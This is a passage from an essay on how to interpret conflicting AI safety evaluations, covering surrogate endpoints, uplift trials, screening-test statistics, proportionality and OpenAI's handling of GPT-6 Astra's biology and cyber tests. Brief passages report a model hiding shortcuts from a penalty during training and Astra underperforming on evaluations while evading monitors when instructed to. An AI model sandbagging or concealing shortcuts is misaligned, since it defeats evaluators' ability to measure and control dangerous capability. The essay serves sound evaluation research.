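| C | 20 | 6.0 | 22 | 5.6 |

The scores predict the outcomes perfectly both before and after the change, yet every user's score rises while their outcome falls. The correlation comes from comparing users of the same version of the chatbot, so it cannot reveal a harm that affects all users of the new version equally.

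Chen, Geng and Jia named this the surrogate paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points* (2007). They showed that it could occur even when a surrogate met the criteria statisticians had already proposed. A test can also make a helpful change look harmful. If a change lowered scores by 2 points but did 1 unit of direct good, the outcome would still rise by 0.4.

The danger became widely known through a trial of heart-rhythm drugs. After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats, and those with many of them are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors hoped suppressing the extra beats would save lives. The *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) included only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo.

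Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo, according to NEJM Journal Watch (1991). The death rates were 8.3% and 3.5%, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to control, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on the placebo. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) advises against treatments designed only to suppress these extra beats.

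Only the count of deaths revealed the harm. A more detailed record of the patients' health might not have given a warning, because the two groups had similar rates of fainting, heart failure, further heart attacks and other non-fatal problems. The researchers could not explain the extra deaths.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) sets out three conditions, from work by Parast and colleagues, that together rule out the paradox:

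- In both the treated and untreated groups, people with a higher surrogate tend to have better outcomes.
- Whatever cutoff you choose for the surrogate, at least as large a share of treated people as of untreated people exceed it.
- Among people with the same level of the surrogate, treated people have better outcomes than untreated people.

These conditions are enough because we can turn the untreated group into the treated group in two steps. First, we raise the untreated group's surrogate levels to match the treated group's, keeping the relation between surrogate and outcome the same. By the first two conditions, this cannot make outcomes worse. Then we replace the untreated group's outcome at each surrogate level with the treated group's. By the third condition, this improves outcomes, so the treated group must do better overall.

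In the chatbot example, the first step adds 0.6 and the second subtracts 1, because the third condition fails. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary for the test to get the sign right. If the direct harm were 0.5 instead of 1, the third condition would still fail, but the total effect would be +0.1 and the test would have the correct sign.

Direct harm is not the only way to get a reversal. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that the paradox is possible even if raising the surrogate improves the outcome on average. Suppose a change affects the outcome only through the score, but there are two equally large groups of users:

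| | Effect of the change on the score | Effect of each point on the outcome | Effect of the change on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | +4 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Group 2 | 0 | +0.8 | 0 |
| Average | +2 | +0.3 | −0.4 |

Multiplying the first two averages gives a benefit of 0.6, but the true average effect is a loss of 0.4, because the change raised scores only among the people for whom higher scores are harmful.

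A test that measures only the surrogate can check the second of Parast and colleagues' conditions but not the other two. Checking the third requires outcome data from people who have experienced the change, which a surrogate is supposed to make unnecessary. Researchers can use outcomes from earlier, similar changes, but then they have to assume that the new one works the same way. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) describes later research on conditions that are easier to test and on how many individuals a treatment could harm while improving their surrogate.

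Among the eight cases, Google's training run comes closest to the paradox, because the penalty changed the ratio of shortcuts taken to shortcuts mentioned. The model took about 1.13 shortcuts for every one it mentioned at the start of training, and about 1.57 by the end. The same number of mentions therefore corresponded to about 1.4 times as many shortcuts after training, so the third condition failed. In METR's study of maintainers, by contrast, the tests overstated how much of the code was acceptable but correctly showed the direction of progress.

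## How to decide which result to trust

An evaluator with two conflicting results could always trust the more detailed test, or always trust the more alarming one. Neither rule works well. The first would put too much weight on four successes against five in the laboratory biology trial. The second would treat a failure caused by a lettered answer as poor medical judgement. It is usually better to find out why the results differ, in this order:

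1. Name the target quantity. METR's survey of technical workers got a median of 3x for speed but only 1.4x to 2x for value, so "how much AI helps" has more than one answer.
2. Check that both tests estimate that quantity. In the trial of symptom advice, naming the right condition turned out to be a poor stand-in for choosing the right care.
3. Compare the intervals. The laboratory trial's main outcome and its pooled estimate had opposite signs but were compatible.
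4. List each test's biases and their direction. In METR's second programming trial, the most serious ones made AI look less helpful than it was.
5. Try each test on cases with known answers, as METR did when it gave maintainers human-written code that their projects had already merged.
6. Change one difference between the tests at a time until the gap closes, as researchers did with the answer format in the triage dispute.
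7. If the gap stays open, act on the cost of each error, as OpenAI did when its biology tests of GPT-6 Astra disagreed.

Steps 1 to 4 need only the published results and will often show no real conflict. Steps 5 and 6 usually need new experiments.

### Naming the quantity

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a 2025 pilot study, recommends defining "uplift" from an explicit risk model, which describes who might cause harm and how. If the concern is a beginner working alone, uplift could mean how much AI changes the share of beginners who finish a procedure. If the concern is a trained team, it could mean how much time AI saves the team on its slowest step. A trial with beginners estimates only the first of these quantities.

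Organisations also use "uplift" to mean different things. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, OpenAI has used it for improvements from one model version to the next, while other organisations use it for improvements in what people can do. Two reports could therefore give very different uplift figures for the same model without contradicting each other.

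### Comparing intervals with the decision

Counting how many studies found an effect can be a misleading way to settle a conflict. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier studies of uplift, meaning how much AI helps people with chemical, biological and similar weapons. A randomized exercise with 15 teams and a trial with 30 experts both found no significant uplift. A trial of two Claude models reported uplift ratios of 2.53 and 1.70. A laboratory pilot with five people in each group found a trend in favour of AI.

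Counting these studies would give them equal weight, but some were too small to detect much. Suppose four of the five people with AI in the pilot had succeeded, and one of the five without AI. Even if AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 21% of the time.

It is more useful to compare each interval with the smallest effect that would change the decision. Suppose a regulator would demand new safeguards if chatbots raised beginners' success in the laboratory by 15 percentage points. The interval from the laboratory trial ran from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 7, which excludes a gain that large for those models and participants, even though the result was not statistically significant. If the regulator would act on a gain of 5 points, the same trial is inconclusive.

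### Turning biases into bounds

When one test's result is probably too low and another's is probably too high, the true value should lie between them, but only if both tests cover the same people and tasks. METR's second programming trial probably understated the time AI saved, and its study of transcripts probably overstated it. But the trial covered open-source developers and the transcripts came from METR's own staff, so the two results aren't lower and upper bounds on the same number.

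OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, many of which the model refused to answer. Counting refusals as failures gave a lower bound of 63.3% on the model's score, and counting them as successes gave an upper bound of 90%. The threshold, based on experts' answers, was 80%, so whether the model reached it depended on how refusals were counted.

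Those percentages correspond to 38 right answers, 6 wrong ones and 16 refusals. The model would have reached the threshold if it had got 10 of the 16 refused questions right. It probably could have, since it got 86% of the questions it answered right, unless the refused questions were much harder. OpenAI used the 90%, the cautious choice for a test of dangerous knowledge. For a test of how useful the model is to biologists, the 63.3% would be more relevant, because a refusal doesn't help them.

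### Checking a test against known answers

A test needs both good and bad cases to show how often it makes each kind of mistake. METR's human-written changes showed how often maintainers reject good code, but not how often they accept bad code.

For many tests, nobody has suitable cases for checking the results. METR knows of only one study that compared people's estimates of AI's effect with a field experiment on the same people, using the same measure. That study, METR's own first programming trial, is too little evidence to work out a general correction for surveys, especially because the tools have changed since then.

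Developers of biology tests often use experts' scores as the standard. OpenAI gave 19 scientists with doctorates a set of questions about faulty laboratory procedures, and set its threshold at 54%, the score that only the top fifth of them exceeded. The threshold shows how a model compares with experts on those questions, but it would take a trial with beginners to show whether a model scoring 54% could guide a beginner through the laboratory work.

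### Changing one difference at a time

OpenAI used this method on a cybersecurity benchmark. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, where a model must attack V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, through public flaws. OpenAI suspected that the model's memory had inflated the score. On one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled and used a different published one.

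OpenAI then built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws in the same software, V8, that had become public too recently for the model to have learned about them in training (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra still took control of the program far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so memory does not explain its whole lead. The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, so the new version can't show exactly how much memory had added to the 100% score.

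### What an easy test can rule out

Many safety evaluations start with a quick test to decide which models need a closer look. Here, a model "passes" if it can do the risky task. Suppose that 20% of models are dangerous, and that 95% of the dangerous ones and 50% of the rest pass an easy test. Out of 1,000 models:

| | Pass | Fail | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Not dangerous | 400 | 400 | 800 |
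| Share that is dangerous | 32% | 2% | 20% |

A failure is stronger evidence than a pass. Failing cuts the probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to about 2%, because dangerous models rarely fail. Passing raises it only to about 32%, since many harmless models pass too.

Both conclusions depend on the pass rates:

| Test | Dangerous models that pass | Other models that pass | Probability of danger after a pass | Probability of danger after a failure |
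|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy test | 95% | 50% | 32% | 2% |
| Easy test with poor elicitation | 60% | 50% | 23% | 17% |
| Easy test that nearly every model passes | 95% | 95% | 20% | 20% |
| Hard test | 80% | 5% | 80% | 5% |

A model's failure on a test is much less reassuring when elicitation is poor, because many dangerous models then fail too. Dangerous models would also fail if they deliberately did badly. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on evaluations without being caught. Because it was following instructions, this is evidence that it can underperform undetected, but not that it tends to.

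The third row describes a saturated test, which has become so easy that a high score no longer distinguishes one leading model from another. This has already happened to many biology benchmarks. In early 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

Passing a hard test is strong evidence that a model is dangerous, but failing one is less reassuring than failing an easy test. In the example, a model that fails the hard test still has a 5% probability of being dangerous, compared with 2% for a model that fails the easy test. An evaluator can use both by giving the hard test only to models that pass the easy one, so that 410 of the 1,000 models skip the hard test. If the two tests make their errors independently, 88% of the models that pass both are dangerous, but the evaluator misses 48 dangerous models, compared with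 40 if every model took the hard test. The errors may not be independent, since poor elicitation could make the same model fail both tests.

### When the gap stays open

Whether to restrict a model depends on both the probability that it is dangerous and how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose releasing a dangerous model is *k* times as bad as needlessly restricting a harmless one. Restricting a model is then the better choice when its probability of danger is above 1/(*k* + 1).

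This means restricting a model that passed the easy test if a wrong release would be more than about twice as bad as a needless restriction, and restricting a model that failed it only if a wrong release would be more than 40 times as bad. If the possible harm is a large disease outbreak, the ratio could easily exceed 40, so even a failure on the easy test would not be enough to justify release. A pass would not be enough to justify a restriction if the harm is a few badly formatted reports.

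Nobody can estimate these costs exactly, but an evaluator often needs to know only which side of 2 or 40 the ratio falls on. Two organisations can make different choices from the same results without either misreading the evidence.

### How much testing to require

Closer tests cost more, so regulators have to decide when to require them. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) applies the EU law principle of proportionality to this decision. Under that principle, a requirement must be suitable (effective enough to serve its purpose), necessary (nothing less burdensome would work as well) and balanced (its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit).

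Their example is a criminal who uses AI to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three evaluations:

| | What it tests | What the result is worth | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Exploiting planted flaws, with the relevant code pointed out | Failure is informative, success is only a weak sign of risk | Low, because it is self-contained and cheap to run |
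| BountyBench | A wider range of tasks, in conditions closer to an expert's work | Shows degrees of ability and where a model fails | Higher, because several systems have to work together |
| CyberGym | Finding and exploiting a larger and more varied set of flaws | The most precise of the three | Apparently the highest |

HonestCyberEval corresponds to the easy test in the calculation above. Mougan and colleagues suggest that a regulator could start with it and require BountyBench or CyberGym only if there are signs of higher risk. They consider all three potentially necessary because each can provide some level of information with fewer resources than the other two.

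They do not quantify the information or the burden, and they say researchers still have no accepted way to do so. One evaluation may be more realistic and another more precise, and there is no obvious way to weigh realism against precision. The final choice therefore requires a value judgement as well as measurements.

Starting with an easy test also assumes that it is easier in every way that matters. HonestCyberEval meets this condition fairly well, since pointing out the relevant code only removes work. A multiple-choice exam may not meet it, even though it supplies the possible answers, because the triage experiments showed that having to choose a letter can make a model fail on a case it handles well in its own words. Failing such an exam would therefore be weaker evidence than it seems that a model lacks the ability being tested.

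### Whether trials with people should decide

Trials with people are often the most detailed tests available. There is a good case for giving them the most weight, because they include the users and a randomly assigned comparison group. Luca Righetti, who helped run the laboratory biology trial, wrote in a February 2026 post for METR that he thinks results like these may be "first among equals" but should not replace other safety tests.

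Righetti mainly worries that a trial may understate what skilled users will achieve. A trial measures the model's ability combined with the participants' ability to use it, and many participants are slow to learn. Other companies may also need months to build tools that make a new model more useful. Someone planning an attack could use those tools and practise for longer than a trial lasts. He adds that nobody yet knows whether trials overstate or understate AI's real-world effects on biology.

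*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes further problems that are specific to AI. A company may update the model during the trial, or people in the comparison group may use AI without permission. The guidelines therefore treat a single trial as evidence about one combination of model, task and users, not about AI in general.

They also ask for stronger statistical evidence for new causal claims, with a significance threshold of 0.5% instead of the usual 5%. A trial would then need about 70% more participants to keep an 80% chance of detecting an effect. The stricter threshold makes false alarms rarer, but it could be dangerous if people took a result that missed it as proof of safety.

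A trial doesn't always cost more than a benchmark. The biology trial cost $1.9 million, while Righetti estimates that two leading biology benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million respectively. Developers can rerun a benchmark on every new model, but he points out that this advantage fades when models outscore experts within months and the benchmark can no longer rule out danger. He considers skilled staff, rather than money, the main constraint on trials, because the biology trial took a team of four more than a year.

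The biology trial cost about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial large enough to settle the question would cost about $6 million, because it would need about 500 people to reliably detect a doubling of beginners' success. The actual cost would probably be lower, since most of the costs are fixed. Righetti also says that adding another model to a trial is straightforward once the participants are there. But if each participant uses only one model, each model will have fewer participants and less precise results.

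Time is the harder problem, because companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out while the biology trial was running. Righetti therefore proposes running trials separately from releases, perhaps twice a year. Companies would keep using benchmarks to check each new model, and the trials would show whether those benchmarks were still a good guide.

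Learning what a benchmark score means for beginners in a laboratory could take a while, because it requires trials of models with different scores. Two trials a year would provide only a few comparisons, each with a wide uncertainty interval.

The proposal also depends on being able to correct a mistake. If a trial finds that a model is more dangerous than expected, a company can tighten the safeguards if it runs the model on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. Righetti says the proposal also fails if the possible harm between trials is intolerable or the wait is too long. If an eight-week trial starts every six months, a model released just after one starts could be in use for nearly eight months before the next one finishes.

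For the same reason, he wants companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, and to think in advance about which results would make them use them. Deciding in advance also makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

### What OpenAI does when its tests conflict

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out a two-stage system much like the one Righetti proposes. OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model, each with a threshold score that suggests the model may have reached a dangerous level of ability. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, can then decide whether the model has reached that level or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. OpenAI says deep dives help ensure that the automated tests are "measuring the right things".

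The framework has no formula for combining conflicting results. The committee considers all the evidence, including how sound each test is, and OpenAI's leaders make the final decision. If no automated test reaches its threshold, the committee may decide not to do a deep dive. That is reasonable if dangerous models rarely score below every threshold, but any that do may never get the deep dive that could catch them.

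The biology tests of GPT-6 Astra show how this works in practice. OpenAI used four tests to judge whether the model could help a beginner create a known biological threat, which the framework calls "High" capability:

| Test | Threshold | Score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Faults in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
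| Practical laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Faults in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Three of the four adjusted scores were above their thresholds, but only two of the unadjusted ones were. OpenAI also suspects that two of the tests the model passed are close to saturation. It still treated the model as High as a precaution, and said that further laboratory studies might change this conclusion. As in the earlier calculation, many harmless models might also pass the tests this model passed, but restricting it makes sense if a missed danger would do much more harm than an unnecessary safeguard.

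OpenAI was similarly cautious about cybersecurity. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), it said that early tests could not rule out "Critical" capability, the highest level in its framework. Before it had a firm answer, it tightened security and paused any internal work on the model that did not meet the new requirements. On 1 September, after more testing, it concluded that the model had reached the Critical level.

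The evidence was still mixed. In OpenAI's tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks without expert guidance. But Irregular, an outside security company, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the company's seven hardest challenges.

Both results can be right. A success proves that a model can do something, but a failure shows only that it did not do it under those conditions. OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular tested it without public internet access. The framework treats any single attempt to elicit a capability as a lower bound on what a model can do, which gives more weight to the successful result. But the Critical level refers to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI's experts tested only a few, so the rating still required judgement.

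OpenAI has since changed parts of this process. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before its public release. The company now also writes safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its standards.

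### What regulators ask for

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should run more extensive evaluations when the results of "lighter-touch" ones warrant them. They should also include a safety margin to cover problems such as poor elicitation. For example, if better tools could plausibly raise a model's score by 10 points, a developer with a danger threshold of 50% would act once the model scored 40%. This margin settles some conflicts in advance, because the developer has to act even if only the test that gives the higher score puts the model over the threshold.

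*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers often leave out such margins. They also use thresholds differently. Meta has treated them as points at which to stop development or withhold a model, while Anthropic and OpenAI have used them to trigger particular safeguards. The same pair of conflicting results could therefore stop a release at one company and lead only to extra safeguards at another.

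According to Ziosi and colleagues, combining evidence from evaluations, uplift studies, usage data and incident reports is an unsolved problem. Other industries have methods for combining evidence about risk, but they usually have long records of accidents to check their estimates against. The most severe risks from AI have few or no past cases.
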